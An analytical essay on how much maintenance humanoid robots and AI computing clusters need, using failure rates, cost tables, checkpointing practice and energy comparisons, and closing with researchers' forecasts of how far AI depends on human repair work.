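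Comparing working lives in years overstates the human body's advantage, because a robot is expected to work more hours each year. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for thirty years works 60,000 hours. RethinkX's *disruptive economics of humanoid robots* assumes that the first commercial humanoids will have a working life of three years, or roughly 20,000 hours, mainly because better models will replace them. A person would take ten years to work that many hours.

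A humanoid robot and a human worker also use similar amounts of energy. Someone who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.9 kilowatt-hours, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours for each hour of an eight-hour working day. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gives a figure of 0.3 kilowatts for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, or 0.3 kilowatt-hours for each hour of work. Unlike a person, Optimus doesn't need energy for evenings and weekends. This comparison excludes the energy used by farms, factories and the computers that run a robot's AI model.

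The human body's biggest advantage may be how little it depends on any single part. Brooks gives a figure of about 17,000 touch receptors on the inside of one hand, and nobody notices the loss of one. If a robot hand had that many sensors, and each lasted ten million hours on average, one would fail about every 588 hours, or three and a half weeks. But the robot's software could learn to ignore dead sensors, so matching human touch needn't mean a repair after every failure, provided engineers can build a skin whose wiring doesn't fail all at once.

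### Why so few robots have human operators

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimated the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant argued that robot bodies were not good enough for most human jobs, even with a human-level AI in control. Human bodies repair themselves, need little maintenance, last for decades and use little energy. The participant cited the rarity of teleoperated robots as evidence, reasoning that plenty of people would steer a robot for a dollar an hour and supply all the intelligence it needed, so the robots must be rare because their bodies are not good enough.

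The argument is clever because it separates the quality of the body from the quality of the mind. But robots could lack human operators for reasons that have little to do with upkeep, such as delayed video, controls that convey no sense of touch, or a high purchase price. Teleoperation has also become more common. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes workers in low-wage countries who oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles, and a 3,000-square-metre site in Shanghai where the company AgiBot has remote-controlled robots practise tasks, partly to collect training data.

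One case supports the opposite conclusion. In October 2024 several Optimus robots served drinks at a Tesla event, almost certainly with people controlling them. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) infers that the hardware was good enough for bar work and the software was not. But serving drinks for an evening tests a body much less than doing it for years.

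More direct evidence about bodies comes from TWIST, a teleoperation system that researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built in 2025 so that a humanoid robot could copy its operator's posture. It worked well, but the robot's motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially when it crouched. If it ran for too long, the robot shut down and collapsed. For that robot at least, the participant was right that a human mind in control would not have been enough.

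The participant was responding to someone who had argued that a very capable AI could manage with existing robots, while a weak one would need a body far better than ours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, similarly tells Lee that she thinks bad brains are holding humanoids back more than bad bodies are. A better brain could reduce some wear, for instance by avoiding long crouches, but it could not stop a cable from breaking after enough bends.

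### A car that runs 20 hours a day

Todd, who co-founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, estimates that mass production could cut the price of a humanoid to about $10,000. If it ran almost continuously for three years, the purchase price would be less than 50 cents an hour. He originally left out maintenance, and guessed that maintaining a car costs less than 10% of its price a year.

A reader objected that an ordinary car is idle most of the time. The average American drives 45,000 miles in three years, but a car on the road 20 hours a day would cover about a million in that time, and might need two engines and three transmissions. The reader reasoned that it would need 22 times as much maintenance, costing about 220% of its purchase price.

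The arithmetic is roughly right. Twenty hours a day for three years is 21,900 hours, so the car would average 46 miles an hour to cover a million miles, which is 22 times 45,000. But Todd's 10% was for one year, and the reader didn't say whether the 220% covered one year or all three. The table shows how large the difference is for a $10,000 robot that works 21,900 hours.

| Maintenance | Cost of robot and maintenance | Cost per hour |
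|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $0.46 |
| 10% of the price each year | $13,000 | $0.59 |
| 33% each year | $19,900 | $0.91 |
| 220% over three years | $32,000 | $1.46 |
| 220% each year | $76,000 | $3.47 |

Todd accepted part of the objection. The revised post assumes 33% a year, which roughly doubles the cost of the hardware. Even the highest figure in the table is well below most wages in rich countries, so a robot could need a lot of maintenance and still be cheap to use.

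The comparison with cars probably exaggerates some costs. Rust and ageing rubber depend more on time than distance, and steady driving is easier on an engine than short trips from cold. But a car has nothing comparable to 40 joints that constantly change direction. The reader's other example, an office photocopier, is closer in that respect. It costs about as much as Todd's robot, contains motors, cameras and computers, and would need frequent repairs if it ran around the clock.

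A percentage of the purchase price is also a poor predictor of repair costs if robots keep getting cheaper. Todd thinks the price could eventually fall to $2,000, but a technician's wages would not fall with it. A $300 visit would be 3% of the price of a $10,000 robot and 15% of the price of a $2,000 one. At some point it would be cheaper to replace the robot than repair it, unless other robots could do the repairs.

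### Breakdowns in factories and laboratories

Real failure figures would settle much of this, but manufacturers publish few of them, and most humanoids haven't been doing work that would produce them. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

The best-known factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure's second model loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation over 11 months with "minimal hardware failures", but doesn't give the number of failures. The illustrative robot with a failure every 500 hours would have broken down two or three times in 1,250 hours, and a company might fairly call that minimal.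 Assembly Magazine also noted that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met their targets, one of which was to get through a shift without human intervention.

Figure identified the forearm as the part that failed most often. Engineers had packed three directions of movement and a circuit board that relayed messages to the wrist into a small space that was hard to keep cool. In the next model, they removed the board and the moving cables and connected the wrist motors directly to the main computer. So a later robot can have fewer parts to break without losing any abilities.

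In May 2026, three of these newer robots sorted packages for 200 hours without a hardware failure, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. This run is too short to show that the robots rarely fail. If only one worked at a time, a model that failed every 500 hours on average would have about a two-in-three chance of completing the run without a failure. If all three worked throughout, the chance would be about 30%. eWeek's *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* adds that the robots swapped roles when their batteries ran low, and that no outside body had audited the demonstration.

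Other companies publish success rates, which don't measure upkeep, because a robot that drops a nut may be in perfect mechanical condition. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports Xiaomi's claim that its humanoid now succeeds 98% of the time at supplying nuts on a car assembly line, up from 90.2% four months earlier. People manage about 99%. At one attempt every 76 seconds, the robot would fail nearly eight times in an eight-hour shift and a person nearly four. Xiaomi has not disclosed how often the robot needed servicing.

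AgiBot's new performance measure has a similar gap. According to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*, it multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and their efficiency, so it doesn't show how many robots are out for repair. A reliable fleet could score the same as a larger one with half its robots under repair.

Robot makers have admitted to problems with humanoids, and these admissions are easier to believe because they are unflattering to the companies. Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, reports that the Chinese manufacturer UBTech puts its Walker S2 at 30% to 50% of a human worker's productivity. A person has to change the robot's hands for different tasks, and its joints need to be more durable for continuous work. Agility Robotics' chief technology officer told Understanding AI about humanoids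 that fell over when they crouched but worked perfectly once they stood up. After thousands of steps, a circuit board in the leg had begun to flex. Crouching then pulled out a cable, and straightening the leg pushed it back in.

Independent observers complain most about heat. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that a year or two ago, the widely used Unitree G1 could carry a light box for five minutes at most before resting for 30 to 60. It now works for five to 15 minutes and rests for ten, so it can work 33–60% of the time, up from about 8–14%. Understanding AI cautions that Unitree uses cheap components, so other humanoids may do better.

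Researchers have had similar trouble. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a humanoid completed five box-stacking trials in a row before motor heating ended the sixth. *Physical AI* describes the ASAP project, in which robots overheated and were damaged while researchers recorded athletic movements. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) tested how well a humanoid opened doors, but left out repeated tests of walking through them because these could have damaged the robot beyond repair. Published success rates may therefore omit the tasks that are hardest on the body.

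Even a robot that sits at a table can be limited by its hardware. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) reports 20 failures by a game-playing robot. Eleven came from the hardware, such as a gripper that didn't close the same way each time, and the other nine were errors of perception or reasoning. Small hardware errors became noticeably more common after about five and a half hours of continuous play. Twenty failures are too few to show that hardware was the bigger problem, but they suggest that better software alone would not have made the robot dependable.

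### Machines that last for years

Factories already use robots that need little attention. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* notes that the robots that automated most of manufacturing usually stay in one place and repeat the same task. Makers of industrial arms commonly advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures. These are company figures too, but customers can check them against decades of experience.

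Suppose an industrial arm with six joints averages 50,000 hours between failures, and only the joints ever fail. Each joint must then average 300,000 hours. A robot with 40 joints of that quality would average 7,500 hours between failures, or about ten months of continuous running, so having many joints doesn't have to mean frequent breakdowns. But joints that reliable are harder to fit in a humanoid. An industrial arm can have big, heavy joints because the floor carries the weight, and it draws its power from the wall. A humanoid has to carry its own motors and batteries, which pushes designers towards smaller parts that run hotter.

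Planetary rovers have to work without any physical repairs. NASA planned for its Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity to work for about 90 days after they landed in January 2004. Spirit lasted six years and Opportunity more than 14. Both kept working as parts failed. When one of Spirit's six wheels stopped turning in 2006, its controllers drove it backwards, dragging the wheel. Opportunity drove with its arm partly extended for years because a shoulder motor had become unreliable. Gusts of wind also cleaned dust off their solar panels, which nobody had counted on.

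The rovers show that a complex machine can survive for years without a mechanic, but the original mission cost about $800 million for the pair, and teams on Earth planned their movements and found ways around each fault. The rovers also moved very little. Opportunity covered 28 miles in its whole life, while Figure says that its robot walked more than 200 miles at BMW. A household robot would have to move more than a few metres a day, so it could not limit wear on its joints by staying mostly still.

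### Robots that repair themselves

Robots that could heal would need less upkeep from their owners, however many parts they had. Lee doubts that ordinary manufacturing can produce anything like the body's self-repairing cells, but engineers have imitated a small part of what those cells do. In 2017, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel built soft grippers and artificial muscles from a rubbery polymer. Cuts in the polymer close after gentle heating because its broken chemical bonds re-form. The polymer would be useful for skin and fingertips, but it would not mend a burnt-out motor or a worn gear.

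Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University tried replacing whole parts. In a 2025 paper on what they called robot metabolism, Philippe Martin Wyder, Lipson and colleagues described bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. The modules crawled together and formed larger robots, which could absorb more modules from their surroundings or from other robots. One pyramid-shaped robot added a module to use like a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. But the robots could only use compatible modules that people had made and fitted with motors and batteries, whereas an animal breaks down its food and builds its own parts from the pieces.

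In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists self-repair, spare parts and the manufacture of new hardware among 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself without people. He concludes that developing all of them could take more than a century. However, he got the difficulty ratings by asking language models, so the estimate summarizes opinion rather than measurements.

A robot doesn't have to heal if another robot can repair it. If each robot broke down once every 500 hours and each repair took eight hours of work, fewer than two robots in every hundred would be busy with repairs. If a repair took longer than a robot worked between breakdowns, the fleet could never keep up. Between those extremes, the robots might need constant maintenance but nothing from people except a supply of parts. Hindustan Times quotes Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory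 Pantograph, who expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. He has a stake in that prediction, and assembling new parts in a tidy workshop is easier than finding a loose cable that fails only when a leg bends.

### What each ability costs

Many useful jobs don't require a body with every human ability. A fixed arm with simple pincers can load a machine or pack identical boxes, and on a wheeled base it can also carry things along a corridor. The table applies the earlier formula to increasingly versatile bodies. It is only illustrative, because it assumes that every joint or motor lasts 20,000 hours and that nothing else fails.

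| Body | Joints and motors | Hours between repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm with pincers | 7 | 2,860 |
| The same arm on a wheeled base | 10 | 2,000 |
| Two such arms on the base | 17 | 1,180 |
| The same, with 20-motor hands instead of pincers | 55 | 360 |
| The same, with 12-joint legs instead of wheels | 64 | 310 |

By this count, hands add far more repairs than legs do. But a broken finger is often only a nuisance, while a broken leg can make the whole robot fall. A wheeled robot stays upright when its power fails, whereas a legged robot needs working motors just to stand still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a test that cut a humanoid's communications 12 times, and each time the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. That is reassuring about a lost signal, but it would not help a robot with a dead battery. Legs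 also make heat harder to avoid, because their motors have to support the body's weight whenever the robot crouches.

Some companies have therefore chosen to build less capable robots. The Brooklyn company Reflex makes a robot that has arms with many joints, but pincers instead of hands and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. Reflex wants the robot's wires to survive at least 20 million bends. That target is demanding but plausible, since a wire that bent every five seconds would reach it after a little over three years of continuous work.

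A durable robot can also partly make up for being slow by working longer hours. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that robots are three to ten times slower than people but could work 20 hours a day. At those speeds, a robot would do between 25% and 83% of what a person does in eight hours, which may be enough to clean an empty office overnight. Upkeep matters so much to the economics because a robot that has to cool down for half of its 20 hours loses half of that output.

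Lee thinks a simpler machine can already do 90% of most tasks if a person puts the box of parts beside it. He also suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. The remaining work would be in places that are hard to redesign, such as the crawl spaces and telephone poles Lee mentions, where a wheeled robot would be useless.

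An AI model could also spread its abilities across several bodies, since the same model can already control robots of different shapes. If they all ran constantly, four machines with ten joints each would need as many repairs as one humanoid with 40, but a failure would stop only one of them, and a machine that stood idle would hardly wear at all. In a kitchen with a fixed arm at the counter and a wheeled cart to carry the plates, the arm could go on cooking if the cart broke down.

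## How much upkeep an AI's computers need

The AI model that controls a kitchen arm and a cart may run in a data centre hundreds of miles away, and an AI with no robot still runs on computers somewhere. Those computers need electricity, cooling and repairs, whether or not they count as a body. Engineers have measured this upkeep much better than that of robots, mainly during training, when thousands of processors work on one model for weeks. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

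### How often the processors stop

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a language model on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused just over half of the unexpected stops, and the other causes included software bugs and network cables. The failure rates of the parts add up, as they do for a robot's joints, so the average for one GPU follows from the average for the cluster:

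- **Length of the period:** 54 days × 24 hours = 1,296 hours
- **Time between unexpected stops:** 1,296 ÷ 419 = about 3.1 hours
- **Equivalent for one GPU:** 3.1 hours × 16,384 = about 51,000 hours, or 5.8 years

On average, a single GPU would therefore run for nearly six years before it or something connected to it stopped the job. That is two and a half times the 20,000 hours assumed earlier for a robot joint, but the cluster had so many GPUs that the job still stopped about eight times a day.

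Newer figures vary widely. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report 175 incidents, including 20 deliberate restarts to change the code or data, in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and that a Meta cluster of 100,000 GPUs had a failure every 18 minutes. The table assumes that each of Meta's servers holds eight GPUs.

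| Training run | GPUs | Time between unplanned stops | Equivalent for one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | 14 hours | 15 years |
| Lablup's cluster | 504 | 78 hours | 4.5 years |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 years |
| Meta, largest cluster | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 years |

The companies don't all count the same events, so the table can't show whose equipment is best. Even within Meta, the rate per GPU was nearly three times higher in the largest cluster than in the job on 32,000 GPUs. Newer equipment or the long connections between buildings may explain this. The 18-minute figure is plausible. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour. Five years is 43,800 hours, which divided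 by 100,000 is about 26 minutes.

Running a trained AI takes far fewer processors at once than training it. Many models can run on a single server with eight GPUs. At the Llama 3 rate, such a server would fail about once every nine months, and software could then send its users to another server running the same model.

### How a checkpoint works

A failure during training does little lasting damage because engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything the cluster needs to carry on from a particular moment. The process usually goes like this:

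1. At the end of a training step, each GPU copies its share of the model's parameters to its server's ordinary memory. It also copies the records that the training method uses to decide how far to adjust each parameter next.
2. The servers write these copies to storage, with a note of which training data the model has already used.
3. When a GPU fails, the others stop too, because each step needs results from all of them.
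4. Software finds the faulty server, removes it from the job and puts a spare in its place.
5. Every GPU loads the latest checkpoint, and the cluster repeats whatever work it had done since then.

The replacement GPU works as well as the old one did, because everything the model has learned is saved as numbers in the checkpoint. Doctors have no such copy to restore from when a person loses part of their brain to a stroke.

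The amount of work repeated after a failure depends on how often the cluster saves. Meta's newer system writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, so a complete restart would repeat about 17 minutes of work on average. ByteDance saves after every step and keeps backups on other machines, which slows training by less than 1%. Lablup's cluster usually saved only every two and a quarter hours. An average of 59 minutes of training was lost each time it stopped abnormally, and reloading took another 33 minutes.

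Saving more often means repeating less work but spending more time on saving. A standard formula gives the best compromise:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

Lablup estimated that a save took 18 seconds and that training stopped abnormally every 56 hours. The second figure covers more kinds of problem than the 17 failures in the table. The best interval between saves was therefore about 45 minutes. If failures came every 18 minutes and saves still took 18 seconds, the best interval would be a little over three minutes, and saving and repeating lost work would take about 18% of the cluster's time.

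Restarting after a failure makes this worse. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training, but at 100,000 GPUs a restart took up to ten minutes, which left only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. The restarted group then copies the current parameters from one of them.

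Checkpoints are less help with silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong results but keeps running. A checkpoint saved after such an error will contain the error, so engineers may have to go back to an older one. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that silent corruption happened every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

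### How much electricity thinking takes

A human brain uses about 20 watts, though some estimates are nearer 12. The table compares it with several computers, assuming electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is cheap for the United States. The figures for the eight-GPU server and the data centre are based on 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power for the rest of the server and for cooling. The other two servers are hypothetical.

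| System | Power | Electricity cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | $0.002 |
| Server with eight GPUs | 11 kilowatts | $1.12 |
| Server using 1,000 times a brain's power | 20 kilowatts | $2 |
| Server using 10,000 times a brain's power | 200 kilowatts | $20 |
| Data centre with 100,000 GPUs | 140 megawatts | $14,000 |

If an AI as capable as a person needed 10,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost more per hour than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 but less than many professionals earn. So a computer can be far less energy-efficient than a brain and still be worth running.

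A data centre uses as much power as 7 million brains, but it serves many people at once. If each of its 12,500 servers handled 80 conversations, a million people could use it at the same time. Each conversation would then take 140 watts, close to the roughly 120 watts a whole human body uses, and cost about 1.4 cents an hour. The figure of 80 conversations is a guess, however, and a model working on a hard problem might need a much larger share of a server.

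Older comparisons make computers look worse. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity*, writes that the Go program AlphaGo used about 50,000 times as much energy as the champion Lee Sedol in a two-hour match in 2016. He puts Lee's consumption at 170 kilocalories, or about 99 watts, which would mean nearly 5 megawatts for AlphaGo. The 50,000 figure seems more likely to be a comparison with a 20-watt brain, which would mean 1 megawatt.

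Winfield also conjectures that simulating something always takes more energy than the thing itself uses. But an AI doesn't have to simulate a brain to do the same work, just as a pocket calculator does sums without simulating a person.

A data centre needs a steady supply of electricity as well as a large one. When all the GPUs training Meta's Llama 3 paused together, for instance to wait for a checkpoint, their power draw could change instantly by tens of megawatts. The GPUs also slowed down in the midday heat, which made the training speed vary by 1% to 2% over the day.

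### Computers whose knowledge would die with them

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that computers could use far less electricity if people stopped expecting them to run exact copies of the same program. A digital chip uses energy to keep every signal clearly on or off, so that a program gives the same result on any chip. An analogue chip could instead do arithmetic with electric currents. If the strength of a connection is how easily it conducts electricity, the current through it is the voltage multiplied by that strength. Voltages of 2 and 5 across connections of strength 3 and 4 produce currents of 6 and 20, which add up to 26 where the wires join.

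Cheap analogue chips would all differ slightly. A network could learn to work with the quirks of its own chip, but the connection strengths it learned would not work properly on another. Hinton called this mortal computation, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. A network on a new chip would have to learn to reproduce the outputs of one on a working chip.

In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) go further and call it "a crucial pathway" to AGI. They say that moving data between a computer's memory and its processor can take nearly 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic, so a chip that calculates inside its memory could save a lot of energy. This is a good reason to redesign chips, but not necessarily to give up copying. If engineers made such chips precisely enough, the same numbers could still work on all of them.

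Saving energy also doesn't make mortal computation necessary for AGI. Cutting a server's electricity from $1.12 an hour to one cent would let more people use AI, but it wouldn't enable the AI to do anything new. AGI would need mortal hardware on energy grounds only if nobody could afford to run it on ordinary hardware, and the costs in the table don't suggest this.

Ororbia and Friston are cautious, saying only that it "may be necessary to consider" mortal computation for AGI. Besides energy, their other reason is that they think intelligence is closely connected to surviving in a world that could destroy it. This repeats the argument about vulnerability, and making a computer's memory impossible to copy doesn't by itself make the computer better at solving problems.

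Energy efficiency matters more for a robot that has to run its AI without a connection to a data centre. An 11-kilowatt server would drain the battery of Tesla's Optimus more than 30 times as fast as the robot's body does. A low-power chip could make such a robot practical, whether or not the chip was mortal.

Mortal computers would need less electricity than ordinary servers, but replacing them would take more work. If a company had 1,000 of them and they lasted 5.8 years on average, one would fail about every two days. Each replacement would have to be taught before it could do any work, whereas a new ordinary server only needs to load a file.

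### What identical copies can share

Copying also lets computers learn together. In Meta's system for 100,000 GPUs, each of the 10 to 20 copies of the model trains on different data. After each step, the copies exchange their gradients, which are lists of how each parameter should change based on the data that copy just processed. Every copy then applies the sum of the gradients, so each one learns from the data that all of them processed.

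This works only because the copies are the same. If connection number 5,000 did a different job in each network, adding up the changes to it would be meaningless. Mortal computers would have to learn from one another's answers, as people do. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second, a person can convey about 200 bits in 20 seconds, while copies of a model with 2 trillion parameters could exchange an adjustment for every parameter in that time.

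Hinton came to think that digital intelligence might turn out to be better than biological intelligence, despite the brain's efficiency, because digital copies can share what they learn so quickly. He suggested this in lectures in 2023.

Copies that share what they learn can also share mistakes. Wan and colleagues point out that one corrupted gradient can affect the parameters on every machine in the training job. In a population of mortal computers, a fault in one could not spread directly to the others. But the ability to combine the experience of many copies is a big advantage for general intelligence.

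### Who does the repairs

Software already handles most interruptions. Meta's Llama 3 run needed significant human intervention only three times in 54 days. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a training run in which someone had to resubmit the job by hand after every error, but adds that this is easy to automate. On Lablup's cluster, however, repeated automatic restarts got training going again in only a third of cases, compared with one in eight for manual restarts.

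Restarting a job doesn't fix the broken part. GPUs can do a little of their own repair by replacing failed memory rows with spare ones. But one GPU on Lablup's cluster used 254 spare rows over about 55 days, then its server stopped detecting it and the operators had to replace the GPU.

Without people to replace parts, a cluster would slowly lose working servers. Hardware problems stopped the Llama 3 training run about six times a day. Many such problems clear up when a server restarts, but if one in ten needed a physical repair and nobody did it, half of the 2,048 servers would be out of use after a little over six years. This estimate is optimistic, since the cooling or the power supply would probably fail much sooner.

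Some of these repairs may be easy for a person but hard for a robot. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run, and unplugging an optical cable and pushing it back in may fix a bad connection. Someone who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google wrote in an online discussion that getting a robot to do this dependably is "really, really hard", whereas a person can do it on about 90 watts and can also debug a neural network. They thought a sealed data centre that repaired everything inside it would be a sign that AI no longer needed people, and that engineers were far from building one.

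This is one person's recollection, and robots have become more dexterous. But a robot that reseats a cable in 98% of attempts could still cause trouble if it knocked a neighbouring cable loose in the other 2%.

In their discussion for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee consider a much harder test, asking when AI systems could keep running and increase their numbers if every human died. The systems would have to run power stations, mine quartz and make chips, as well as repair servers. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

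They disagree partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on such knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work much of it out by trial and error. If she is right, general intelligence would reduce the need for maintenance by humans. But trial and error is slow when each trial means running a chip factory, and the AI's existing chips would keep failing in the meantime.

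Lee also expects that people will still be needed when machines do 95% to 99% of the work. For example, a mine in Chile would still need someone on site for the tasks its machines couldn't do. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map what each of them does and track how the number changes. That data would be better evidence than either forecast.

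*Synthesizing Methuselah* (Gibson, 2023) argues that an AGI might never age, because people could replace its worn-out hardware or move it to other machines, which they can't do with a brain. But the paper notes that the AGI would need others to supply electricity, software updates and repairs for as long as it existed. An AI with replaceable hardware could therefore still need a lot of upkeep. If a company replaced every server in a data centre after five years, the AI would keep everything it had learned, but the company would have to buy all the servers again.
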